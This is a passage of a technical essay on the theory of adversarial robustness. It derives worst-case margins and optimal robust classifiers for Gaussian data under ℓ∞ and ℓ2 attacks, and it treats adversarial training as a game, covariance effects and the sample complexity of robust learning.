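The margin of a linear classifier on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, which is a sum with one term, y·wᵢδᵢ, for each feature. The ℓ∞ norm limits each change separately, so the adversary can make every term as negative as possible at the same time, by setting δᵢ to -yε where wᵢ is positive and to +yε where it is negative. Each term then equals -ε|wᵢ|, and

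worst-case margin = y(w·x) - ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst perturbation depends on the label and on the signs of the weights but not on x, so it moves every example of a class by the same amount.

The inner maximisation, which Mądry and colleagues could only approximate for networks, therefore has an exact solution here. For a soft-margin SVM, adversarial training means minimising

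E[ max(0, 1 - y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²

where λ sets the strength of the ordinary penalty on large weights. Compared with standard training, the only new term is ε‖w‖₁. Every unit of weight costs ε, however informative the feature is. Statisticians often add a similar ℓ1 penalty to a loss in order to set small weights to zero. Here the cost is inside the loss, so it has no effect on examples whose worst-case margin is already at least 1.

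### Why the threshold is η

A positive weight wᵢ on a weak feature adds wᵢη to the margin on average, and the attack removes wᵢε. The average net contribution is

wᵢ(η - ε)

If ε is at least η, the best weight on a weak feature is exactly zero. A positive wᵢ doesn't raise the average margin, and it adds noise. Independent noise can't lower the average loss because the loss is convex, so losing some margin raises it at least as much as gaining the same amount lowers it. A negative wᵢ is worse, with an average contribution of -|wᵢ|(η + ε). Setting wᵢ to zero therefore doesn't raise the average loss, and it reduces the penalty on large weights.

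If ε is below η, putting a small positive weight on a weak feature lowers the average loss at a rate of (η - ε) times the share of examples that still have a positive loss. When the weight is very small, the noise it adds is negligible by comparison, so the feature keeps some weight. The threshold at which adversarial training drops the feature is therefore exactly η.

The published proof by Tsipras and colleagues gives the average contribution as 2η - ε, which would put the threshold at 2η. Their theorem is unaffected because it assumes ε ≥ 2η, where both expressions are zero or negative. The theorem states that minimising the adversarial loss leads to a classifier that uses only x₁ and whose standard and robust accuracy are both p for any ε below 1. In the earlier example p is 95%, while the Bayes-optimal classifier has a robust accuracy of 0.6% at ε = 0.06.

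The range up to 1 applies to attacks on the trained classifier. With a training budget of 0.9 or more, the SVM would drop x₁ too, since the average of y·x₁ is 2p - 1 = 0.9. All its weights would then be zero, although x₁ alone still gives a robust accuracy of 95%. This happens because the training loss depends on a feature's average and not on whether the attack can flip the feature's sign, which determines robust accuracy.

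When ε is below the threshold, the weak features are still worth using, but with less weight. Suppose ε is 0.02 in the earlier example with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. The Bayes-optimal classifier then has a robust accuracy of 91.9%, lower than the 95% from using x₁ alone. Reducing the weak features' weights to a third of their original values, in proportion to η - ε, raises robust accuracy to 95.8%.

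### The optimal robust classifier for Gaussian data

The same trade between a feature's mean shift and the cost of its weight determines the best robust classifier for any two-class Gaussian mixture. Suppose both classes are equally common, with means μ and -μ and shared covariance Σ. The adversary looks for the direction in which the budget brings the class centres closest together, relative to the noise:

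z* = the z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ 1 that minimises (μ - εz)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ - εz)

The optimal robust classifier is linear, with weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ - εz*)

and its robust accuracy is Φ( √( (μ - εz*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ - εz*) ) ). This is the Bayes-optimal classifier for data whose means have moved from μ to μ - εz*.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) first proved that a linear classifier is optimal here, in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. They paired examples from opposite classes that the adversary can turn into the same input. A classifier can get at most one example of each pair right, which limits its robust accuracy. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar simplified the result in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, and the formula above follows their version. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) extended the result to classes of unequal size in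 *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues used a different method to derive optimal classifiers for unequal classes in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*.

The first half of the proof finds an upper limit on robust accuracy. Whatever the classifier is, the adversary can subtract yεz* from each input. The attacked data are then a Gaussian mixture with means μ - εz* and -(μ - εz*). No classifier can be more accurate on this mixture than the Bayes-optimal one, so the Bayes-optimal accuracy is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

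Second, the linear classifier with the weights above reaches the limit, because subtracting yεz* is also the worst attack on it. If some other allowed attack lowered its margin further, moving z* slightly towards that attack would bring the centres closer together, which contradicts the choice of z*. Since the limit applies to every classifier, a deep network can't do better. Dobriban and colleagues also proved that, for one-dimensional data and under some conditions, any classifier with nearly optimal robust accuracy must be close to a single threshold.

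When the features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, the adversary can treat each one separately. If a mean is larger than ε, the adversary reduces it by ε, and otherwise moves it to zero. The optimal weights are

wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| - ε, 0)

This operation, called soft thresholding, subtracts ε from the absolute value of each mean and sets the weight to zero if that absolute value is ε or less.

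Adversarial training with the exact attack finds weights proportional to the soft-thresholded means. The worst-case margin is Gaussian, with mean w·μ - ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation equal to the length of w. For weight vectors of the same length, the standard deviation is fixed, so any loss that falls as the margin grows has its lowest expected value where the margin's mean is highest. The soft-thresholded weights maximize that mean. If every feature's mean is at most ε, all the weights are zero and no classifier does better than guessing under the attack.

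### An example with 901 features

Suppose one feature has mean 2 and another 900 have mean 0.1, all with variance 1. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses the vector of means μ as its weights w, and its standard accuracy is Φ(√(4 + 900 × 0.01)) = Φ(3.61), or 99.98%. The weak features contribute 9 of the 13 units of w·μ, which is most of the classifier's margin.

The standard classifier's weights add up to 2 + 90 = 92. An adversary with ε = 0.2 can therefore reduce the margin by 0.2 × 92 = 18.4, more than its average of 13. Robust accuracy falls to Φ((13 - 18.4)/3.61), or about 6.7%. The optimal robust classifier for this budget uses only the first feature. Its standard accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%, and its robust accuracy is Φ(1.8), or 96.4%.

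| ε | Optimal robust weight on the strong feature | Optimal robust weight on each weak feature | Standard accuracy of the robust classifier | Robust accuracy of the robust classifier | Robust accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.31% | 99.01% |
| 0.075 | 1.925 | 0.025 | 99.84% | 98.06% | 95.47% |
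| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 97.72% | 97.13% | 85.40% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 97.72% | 96.41% | 6.71% |

At ε = 0.05, the weak features keep half their weight and still contribute slightly more than half of the average margin on unperturbed data. Dropping them at this point would be a mistake, because the first feature alone has a robust accuracy of only 97.4%. They lose their last weight at ε = 0.1. (How much standard accuracy a robust classifier has to give up in general is a separate question.)

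Each further increase in the adversary's budget ε does less damage to the optimal robust classifier. The number inside Φ falls from 3.61 at ε = 0 to 2.46 at 0.05 and 1.90 at 0.1, but only to 1.80 at 0.2. Bhagoji and colleagues explain that once the adversary has moved a feature's mean to zero, a larger budget can't make that feature any less useful.

Two datasets that are equally easy to classify without an adversary can differ greatly in how hard they are to classify robustly. Dan and colleagues compare a dataset in which all d features have mean 6/√d with one in which a single feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean 0. The best classifier has a standard accuracy of Φ(6) on both, which is about one error in a billion examples. When the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d, no classifier does better than guessing on the first dataset, but the best robust accuracy on the second is still Φ(6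 - 6/√d), which is almost perfect when d is large.

### Why an ℓ2 adversary leaves the proportions unchanged

An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation, so the adversary has to divide it among the features. The worst perturbation points directly against w and reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂ instead of ε‖w‖₁. If all features have variance 1 and no correlations, the noise in the margin is also proportional to ‖w‖₂, and

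robust accuracy = Φ( w·μ/‖w‖₂ - ε )

The attack subtracts the same amount for every choice of weights, so the weights with the best standard accuracy are also the most robust. Dobriban and colleagues say the optimal classifier behaves as if μ were multiplied by 1 - ε/‖μ‖₂, which shrinks every feature's mean in the same proportion.

In the example with 901 features, ‖μ‖₂ is 3.61, so an ℓ2 budget of 1.8 halves all the means. The Bayes-optimal classifier then has a robust accuracy of Φ(1.81), or 96.5%. Using only the strong feature, which is the best response to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, would reduce this to Φ(0.2), or 57.9%.

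Yet each weak feature on its own is non-robust under this ℓ2 budget, because the adversary could shift it by 1.8, or 18 times its mean. The adversary can't shift all 900 that far at once. If it spreads the budget evenly, it shifts each by only 1.8/√900 = 0.06, which is less than the mean of 0.1. A sum of features can be robust even when each feature in it is not, so checking features one at a time doesn't always show which ones a robust classifier should use.

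Bhagoji and colleagues trace the difference to a mismatch between the norm that limits the adversary and the norm that describes the noise in the data. Gaussian noise with equal variances spreads equally in all directions, and an ℓ2 budget allows perturbations of the same length in every direction. An ℓ∞ budget allows much longer perturbations when they change many features. For example, changing each of 901 features by 0.2 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6. When the variances are unequal, an ℓ2 budget no longer matches the noise and can change the best weights too.

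The proportions can also survive an ℓ∞ adversary. For uncorrelated features, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that this requires all the non-zero means to have the same size and to be at least ε in size. They doubt that real data ever meet this condition. In a simpler setting with a loss of -y(w·x), a cap on ‖w‖₁ can have the same effect as the adversary, because it makes standard training put all its weight on the features with the largest mean. Adversarial training then makes no difference unless ε exceeds that mean.

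When one class is more common, an ℓ2 adversary leaves the direction of w unchanged but moves the decision threshold. Suppose 20% of examples are labeled +1, ‖μ‖₂ is 1 and ε is 0.5. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts +1 when μ·x exceeds ln(4)/2, or 0.69. The formula of Dobriban and colleagues doubles this threshold to 1.39. The adversary has halved the evidence from the features, so the classifier should rely more on the rarity of +1.

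When three classes have centres on one line, the change can be abrupt. Dobriban and colleagues considered classifiers that assign inputs between two parallel boundaries to the middle class. If the boundaries are less than 2ε apart, the adversary can push every input between them across one or the other. The optimal robust classifier of this type therefore either keeps the boundaries more than 2ε apart or never predicts the middle class. A small change in how common that class is can switch the optimal classifier from one to the other.

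### Adversarial training as a game

The derivations so far assume that the developer minimises a loss that includes the term ε‖w‖₁. In practice, developers usually alternate between attacking the current classifier and updating it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that the two procedures can lead to different results.

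Balcan and colleagues describe training as a zero-sum game. The adversary chooses a perturbation for each example to raise the SVM loss, and the defender chooses w to lower it. Each feature has mean μᵢ in one class and -μᵢ in the other. The features are independent given the label, but they don't have to be Gaussian. The researchers call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, the threshold derived above.

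In the alternating version, each player makes the best possible response to the other's last move. Suppose η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06, and the defender begins with positive weights on the weak features. The adversary's best response reverses their correlation with the label. The defender then fits the perturbed examples and learns negative weights. The next attack therefore pushes the features in the opposite direction, which makes their original correlation stronger:

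| Round | Weak weights before the attack | Average of y·xᵢ after the attack | Weak weights after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.03 - 0.06 = -0.03 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | 0.03 - 0.06 = -0.03 | Negative |

In their first theorem, Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature is always followed by either zero or a weight of the opposite sign. Training can therefore converge only if these weights shrink to zero. They also prove that the weights don't shrink to zero in a generalised shifted-Gaussian model if ε is more than twice every weak feature's mean, x₁ is not too reliable, and both the number of weak features and λ are large enough. Under these conditions, each attack leaves the weak features correlated with the label in one direction or the other, so the defender always gains by using them.

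In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Balcan and colleagues proved that this game has one, and that every equilibrium has the same weights, with zero on each non-robust feature. In the equilibrium they construct, the adversary shifts each robust feature by the full budget but each non-robust feature only by its own mean. The non-robust features then average zero in both classes, so the defender can learn nothing from them. The adversary can't gain by shifting them further, since a feature with zero weight doesn't affect the loss.

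The optimal attack on Gaussian data with equal variances also moves small means exactly to zero, which removes those features' correlation with the label and makes the defender stop using them. A full-budget attack does more damage to the current classifier, but it creates a new correlation that the next classifier can learn.

The defender can also reach the equilibrium weights by minimising the loss with ε‖w‖₁ included. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training and prove that it gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. It avoids the cycle because the ε‖w‖₁ term adjusts as w changes, so reversing the sign of a weight gives the defender no benefit.

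Whether the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises depends on its rules. Balcan and colleagues mention an earlier result that no such equilibrium exists if the adversary attacks only when the attack changes the prediction. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist in a more general game if both players may randomise, and suggests that choosing at random among several classifiers could improve robustness.

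### Consequences for training in practice

Balcan and colleagues compared optimal adversarial training with the alternating procedure on artificial data with p = 0.7, ε = 0.02 and about 2,000 weak features, each with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. Optimal adversarial training reached 70% accuracy, both standard and robust, as expected for a classifier that uses only x₁. The alternating procedure reached 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. It gave the weak features both positive and negative weights, but the positive ones were larger, which explains the perfect standard accuracy.

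They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps on each set of perturbed images. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% for optimal adversarial training and 20% for the alternating procedure. The alternating classifier's weights also changed almost three times as much from round to round.

The number of gradient steps per round mattered greatly. With one step, the two procedures had similar robust accuracy. With two steps, the alternating procedure's robust accuracy fell by 10%, and with three by almost 20%. Balcan and colleagues found this surprising, but the formula for the worst attack offers an explanation. On the first step, both procedures have the same gradient, because holding the perturbation fixed at its worst value gives the same derivative as the term ε‖w‖₁. Later steps differ because the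 alternating procedure keeps using the same perturbed images even after a weight has changed sign. A feature that the attack has reversed still looks reversed, so each extra step pushes its weight further in the wrong direction.

Developers should therefore compute new perturbations after every update, as adversarial training usually does, rather than fit each set of perturbed examples closely. For a linear classifier, they can avoid the problem by using the exact adversarial loss. They also shouldn't treat a low loss on the latest perturbed examples as evidence of robustness. In the first round of the table above, with 10,000 weak features, reversing the sign of their average would classify 99.87% of the perturbed examples correctly but misclassify 99.87% of the unperturbed ones.

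The non-convergence theorem doesn't show that adversarial training of neural networks fails. It assumes that both players find their best response in every round, whereas network training takes small steps against an approximate attack. It also assumes independent features, but the pixels of an image are not independent. Defining a non-robust feature by its mean is also a simplification. Balcan and colleagues point out that two classes can have the same mean on a feature but distributions shaped so differently that no small perturbation makes them look alike.

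A related problem may nevertheless occur in networks. Adversarially trained networks often show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes this to non-robust features that the network wrongly memorises after the learning rate drops, and notes the similarity to a defender that fits non-robust features in the linear game. The similarity is informal, because the equilibrium theory covers simple models and does not describe how a network changes during training.

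## What changes when features differ in variance or are correlated?

A second Gaussian model, from Ilyas and colleagues, allows features to have different variances and to be correlated. Adversarial perturbations with bounded ℓ2 norm don't change the best weights when all variances are equal, but they do in this more general case. Two features are then enough to make an accurate classifier fragile, whereas it takes thousands in the shifted-Gaussian model.

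### Directions that are informative and cheap to attack

The data follow the two-class Gaussian mixture N(yμ, Σ), with both labels equally common. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, one with a mean shift of 1 and a variance of 1. The other has a mean shift of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, so its standard deviation is also 0.1. Either feature alone gives the right label with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%.

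On a scatter plot, each class forms a flat cloud ten times as wide as it is tall, one centred at (1, 0.1) and the other at (-1, -0.1). The centres are 0.2 apart vertically, which is small compared with the width of the clouds. An adversary who moves the low-variance feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class therefore shifts it by the full distance between the centres, and the accuracy of predicting from that feature alone falls to Φ(-1), or 15.9%. The same step reduces the accuracy of predicting from the high-variance feature alone only to Φ(0.8), or 78.8%.

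The Mahalanobis distance measures lengths relative to the spread of the data:

distance between a and b = √( (a - b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a - b) )

For uncorrelated features, the Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation before applying the usual distance formula. With standard deviations of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, a step of 0.2 has a Mahalanobis length of 0.2 horizontally and 2 vertically. The Bayes-optimal weights, Σ⁻¹μ, also depend on the covariance matrix Σ and are (1, 10) here. A vertical step therefore changes the classifier's score ten times as much as a horizontal step of the same size, although both use the same amount of the adversary's budget.

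The mismatch would disappear if the budget limited the Mahalanobis length instead, because dividing each feature by its standard deviation would then give equal variances and an ℓ2 budget. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) analyses budgets of this kind.

Even if every feature has the same variance, correlation can create a direction with a useful signal that a small perturbation can cancel. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. Their difference, divided by √2 to preserve lengths, has a variance of only 0.01. If the label shifts the two pixels' means by about 0.07 in opposite directions, either pixel alone predicts the label correctly 52.8% of the time, while their difference does so 84.1% of the time. An adversary can cancel this signal by changing each pixel by about 0.07.

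Rotating the axes doesn't change ℓ2 lengths, so one can always replace correlated features with uncorrelated directions, the eigenvectors of Σ. Ilyas and colleagues do this and treat Σ as diagonal. This would not work for an ℓ∞ budget, because rotating the axes can change ℓ∞ lengths.

Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the effective number of directions in which images of one class vary. This number is the square of the summed variances along the covariance eigenvectors, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals the total number of directions when all the variances are equal. For each CIFAR-10 class it was only about 10, although each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Images of one class therefore vary little in most directions, but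 those directions help a classifier only if the class means differ along them.

### How much an adversary can raise the loss

The learner in this model doesn't choose weights directly. It estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable, and then predicts the more probable label, sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ). Its loss on an example is the negative log-likelihood,

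½ (x - yμ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x - yμ) + ½ ln det Σ + constant

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the input and the centre of its class. With unlimited data and no adversary, the learner recovers the true μ and Σ, and therefore the Bayes-optimal classifier.

Theorem 1 gives the increase in loss that an adversary can cause for this standard learner. The adversary has no fixed budget but pays for the size of each perturbation, at a price C:

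increase in loss = tr[ (I + (CΣ - I)⁻¹)² ] - d

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and d is the number of features. The printed theorem uses a penalty of C‖δ‖₂ on the adversary, but the attack in the proof is the best one for a penalty of C‖δ‖₂². The proof also drops the factor ½ from the log-likelihood, so the formula gives the average increase in squared Mahalanobis distance, which is twice the increase in the negative log-likelihood.

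The formula can be derived one direction at a time. If a direction has variance σ² and an input lies a distance v from its class centre along it, the best perturbation is v/(Cσ² - 1), which multiplies the deviation by Cσ²/(Cσ² - 1). The squared deviation divided by σ² averages 1 before the attack and the square of this factor afterwards. Summing the increases over all directions gives the theorem. The penalty C has to exceed 1/σ² in every direction, or the adversary could gain without limit by moving inputs ever further away.

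With C = 3 and both variances equal to 1, the attack stretches both deviations by a factor of 1.5, and the loss increases by 2 × 2.25 - 2 = 2.5. With variances of 1.5 and 0.5, which have the same total, the stretch factors are 1.29 and 3, and the loss increases by 1.65 + 9 - 2, or about 8.7, almost all of it from the low-variance direction.

For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when all variances are equal. The stretch factor rises more and more steeply as the variance falls, so if two directions start with equal variance, moving some from one to the other raises the factor in the narrower direction more than it lowers it in the wider one.

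The theorem supports a weaker claim than the conclusion Ilyas and colleagues draw, which is that adversarial vulnerability arises exactly from a mismatch between the data's metric and the adversary's. When the variances are equal, the two metrics agree up to a constant factor, but the loss still rises by 2.5. The formula also doesn't contain μ, so a low-variance direction adds the same amount to the increase whether or not its mean shifts with the label. A large increase in loss can therefore come from directions that are useless for classification.

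### What robust training does to the covariance

Theorem 2 describes a learner that fits μ and Σ to perturbed data. It still learns the true mean, because the attack stretches each cloud symmetrically about its centre. The covariance it learns is

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ depends on the budget, with a larger ε giving a smaller λ. As ε approaches zero, λ goes to infinity and Σ_r approaches the true Σ.

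The formula describes a balance between attack and fit. If the learner assigns variance r to a direction, the adversary stretches deviations along it by a factor of λr/(λr - 1). The learner then fits the variance of the stretched data, so at the solution

r = σ² · ( λr/(λr - 1) )²

Solving this quadratic equation for r gives the theorem's formula for one direction. The learned variance exceeds the true one by between 1/λ and 2/λ, which matters little for a large variance but a great deal for a small one. With λ = 10, the learner in the two-feature example gets the following values:

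| | High-variance feature | Low-variance feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 1 | 0.1 |
| True variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance learned from attacked data | 1.19 | 0.137 |
| Inverse of the true variance | 1 | 100 |
| Inverse of the learned variance | 0.84 | 7.3 |
| Weight after standard training | 1 | 10 |
| Weight after robust training | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The learner no longer gives the low-variance feature ten times the weight of the other, but still uses that feature. Adversarial training under an ℓ∞ budget, by contrast, gives a weak feature zero weight once the budget reaches that feature's mean shift.

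An ordinary penalty on large weights has a similar effect. With a squared-error loss, a penalty of β‖w‖₂² produces weights proportional to (Σ + βI)⁻¹μ, the same weights as adding β to every variance would. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) derives the same penalty in a different way, using the same kind of two-feature Gaussian example. It penalises features whose distribution changes quickly when the input changes, as measured by Fisher information. For a weighted sum of the inputs plus standard Gaussian noise, the Fisher information equals ‖w‖₂².

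The proof of Theorem 2 uses a slightly different problem, in which the adversary chooses one linear map for all inputs and the squared length of the perturbation only has to average ε², whereas in the original problem every perturbation has length ε. When the perturbation is spread over many directions, nearly all the lengths are close to ε, and the two problems converge as the number of dimensions grows. With two features they differ, because the linear map hardly moves an input near its class centre but moves one far from it much further.

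The theorem also covers only budgets below some ε₀. Its proof guarantees the formula when ε² is below the smallest variance, which is 0.01 in the example. Setting λ = 10 corresponds to ε² = 0.081 (ε ≈ 0.285), which is outside that range.

An earlier result closes this gap for the version with a linear map. In *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018) wanted to estimate an inverse covariance matrix that works well for every normal distribution close to the one fitted to the data. They measured closeness by the Wasserstein distance, whose square is the lowest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary's linear map moves the data in this way, and their solution is the inverse of Σ_r. They proved this for every radius and showed that the learned variances become more nearly equal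 as the radius grows.

### Why robust models' gradients look more meaningful

The gradient of a classifier's output with respect to its input shows which small changes to the input would affect the output most. For image networks, one can display it as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues observed that these pictures make more sense to people when the network is adversarially trained. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same pattern in face recognition, where the gradients of adversarially trained models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of a face.

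Theorem 3 offers an explanation in the Gaussian model. A linear classifier's gradient points along its weights, which are Σ⁻¹μ for the standard learner and Σ_r⁻¹μ for the robust one. Ilyas and colleagues compare this direction with μ, the direction from one class centre to the other. If κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, the cosine of the angle between the two directions can be as low as

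2√κ / (1 + κ)

This lower limit rises as κ falls towards 1. Robust training makes the variances more equal, so it has a better worst case than standard training. In the example, κ falls from 100 to 8.7 and the largest possible angle falls from 79° to 53°.

The theorem compares each learner at its own worst μ, and the two vectors differ. The standard learner's worst case occurs when the two features are equally informative, as in the example. For that μ, robust training reduces the angle from 79° to 35°. With two features, robust training reduces the angle for every μ except those along an axis, where the angle is already zero.

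However, a gradient that points from one class centre to the other may not look meaningful to people. The difference between the average dog and the average cat, for example, may be an unrecognisable blur. A linear classifier's gradient also has the same direction for every input, whereas the gradients that people find meaningful depend on what is in the particular image.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, gave an explanation that allows for such differences. They assumed that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface in the space of all pixel values, and proved that a network's gradient points along this surface if the network is much less sensitive to small random changes that leave the surface than to changes along it. In the Gaussian model, low-variance directions play a similar role to the directions that leave the surface.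 They found this difference in sensitivity in networks trained with several robustness methods, but did not prove that robust training has to produce it.

Their experiments also contradict the Gaussian model's prediction that alignment with μ keeps improving as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, they compared gradients with an image-generating model's estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable for its class. As robust training got stronger, the similarity rose and then fell. The most heavily regularised networks also became less sensitive to changes along the surface, and their accuracy dropped sharply. In the Gaussian model, the two-feature classifier's standard accuracy never drops below 84.4%.

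### Fitting a density instead of reducing errors

The model's adversary tries to make each input improbable for its own class rather than to get it misclassified. It pushes the input further from its class centre, roughly along the line from the centre through the input. This moves half of the inputs away from the decision boundary, so the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer for them. Training against this attack therefore may not produce the learner with the highest robust accuracy.

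In the two-feature example with ε = 0.285, robust maximum likelihood has a robust accuracy of 76.0%, close to the 76.8% of the optimal robust classifier for this budget. Even the high-variance feature alone reaches 76.3%. Standard training has a robust accuracy of 27.0%, but its standard accuracy is 92.1%, compared with 86.1% for robust maximum likelihood.

The result is worse if the low-variance feature has a mean shift of 0.5 instead of 0.1. This shift is larger than the adversary's budget, so the feature is robust as well as highly informative, and the standard classifier has a robust accuracy of 98.9%. But Σ_r doesn't depend on μ, so the robust learner still reduces the feature's inverse variance from 100 to 7.3. Its robust accuracy is 95.9%, so training against the adversary has made the classifier less robust. A low variance makes a direction non-robust only if the mean shift along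 it is also small.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) studies linear classifiers that minimise a classification loss instead. The inputs come from a single Gaussian, and the label depends on a fixed weighted sum of the features. Separate matrices describe the variances of the data, how far the attacker can move an input in each direction, and how far the training perturbations can move it. The mismatch between metrics still matters here. If all features are of one type, adversarial training changes neither standard nor robust accuracy once there are very many examples per feature. With two types that differ in robustness, protecting the less robust type more strongly leaves fewer correct predictions that the attacker can overturn, but it increases errors on unperturbed inputs. It improves robust accuracy overall when the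 attack is weak enough.

Tanner and colleagues also distinguish attacks along directions that matter for the label from attacks along directions that don't. The formulas for the maximum-likelihood learner don't include this distinction. A large enough training budget can completely neutralise an attack that concentrates on irrelevant directions. If the attack concentrates on relevant ones, robust accuracy is highest at an intermediate training budget, which the developer has to find by testing several values.

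## How does a limited training set add non-robust features?

The classifiers in the previous sections are fragile even when the learner knows the data distribution exactly. A finite training set makes them fragile in another way, because each weight also picks up chance correlations between its feature and the label. These correlations do little harm on ordinary test data, but an adversary can exploit all of them at once. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that training a robust classifier can therefore take far more examples than training an accurate one, even on data where a single classifier could be both robust and accurate.

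### High standard accuracy from one example

Their model is a two-class Gaussian mixture with equal variances. The input x follows N(yμ, σ²I), the mean μ has length √d, and the noise σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of μ is +1 or -1, and σ is 5, which is half of d^(1/4). Each feature then predicts the label correctly 57.9% of the time. Someone who knew μ would use it as the weights of a linear classifier and get a standard accuracy of Φ(√d/σ) = Φ(20). Against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the robust accuracy would be Φ(10). Both are practically 100%, so this distribution doesn't force a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy.

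The learner doesn't know μ and sees only one labelled example. It multiplies the input by its label and uses the result as the weights, w = yx. Each weight is the correct value plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, so about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. The classifier is nevertheless almost always right on new examples:

standard accuracy = Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂) ) ≈ Φ( 10,000 / 2,550 ) = 99.996%

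The noise in the weights is independent of the noise in a new example, so their products are negative as often as positive and mostly cancel. The signal grows in proportion to d, but the noise grows only in proportion to σ²√d, so their ratio is proportional to √d/σ². This ratio stays constant if σ grows as d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues chose this growth rate so that one example would be enough at any d. They proved that if σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), the standard accuracy is at least 99% with high probability.

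On the training example itself, the noise is multiplied by itself, so it doesn't cancel. It contributes about σ²d = 250,000 to the margin, 25 times as much as the signal. This correlation is due to chance and disappears in a new sample.

### Why the same classifier is fragile

An ℓ∞ adversary lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. This norm adds up the absolute values of the weights, so noise in them can't cancel. The average absolute weight would be 1 if the learner knew μ, but after one example it is about 4.07. The adversary can therefore remove 40,700ε from an average margin of 10,000, which is enough to eliminate it at ε = 0.25.

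For general d, when σ is large, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ, so the attack removes about 0.8εσd from a margin of d. It cancels the margin at ε ≈ 1.25/σ. Since σ grows as d^(1/4), this threshold shrinks as d^(-1/4), while the classifier that uses μ itself withstands any ε somewhat below 1.

Averaging y·x over n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n. For the example with d = 10,000, typical results are:

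| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 99.996% | 99.0% | 47.3% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | 2.15 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | 99.97% | 28.6% |
| 10 | 1.51 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | 99.6% |
| μ known | 1.00 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

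The attack leaves some margin only if 0.8εσ/√n is below about 1, so n must exceed roughly 0.64ε²σ². This minimum grows in proportion to ε²√d. With 100 million features and σ = 50, one example is still enough for above 99.99% standard accuracy, but reaching 99% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 takes about 500 examples.

The noise in the weights is not a useful feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it, because it has almost no correlation with the label on new data. It makes the classifier's whole weighted sum non-robust even though every feature in the data is robust at ε = 0.5. This fragility comes from the sample, so more data can remove it, whereas the trade-off in the shifted-Gaussian model remains even with unlimited data.

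### Upper and lower bounds on the number of examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging works once the number of training examples, n, reaches the order of ε²√d. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, one example is enough for 99% robust accuracy with high probability when the budget ε is at most d^(-1/4)/4. When ε is between d^(-1/4)/4 and 1/4, 64ε²√d examples are enough.

Their lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including deep networks and methods that need unlimited computing time. It assumes that nature draws each entry of μ from N(0, 1). If

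n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 ln d)

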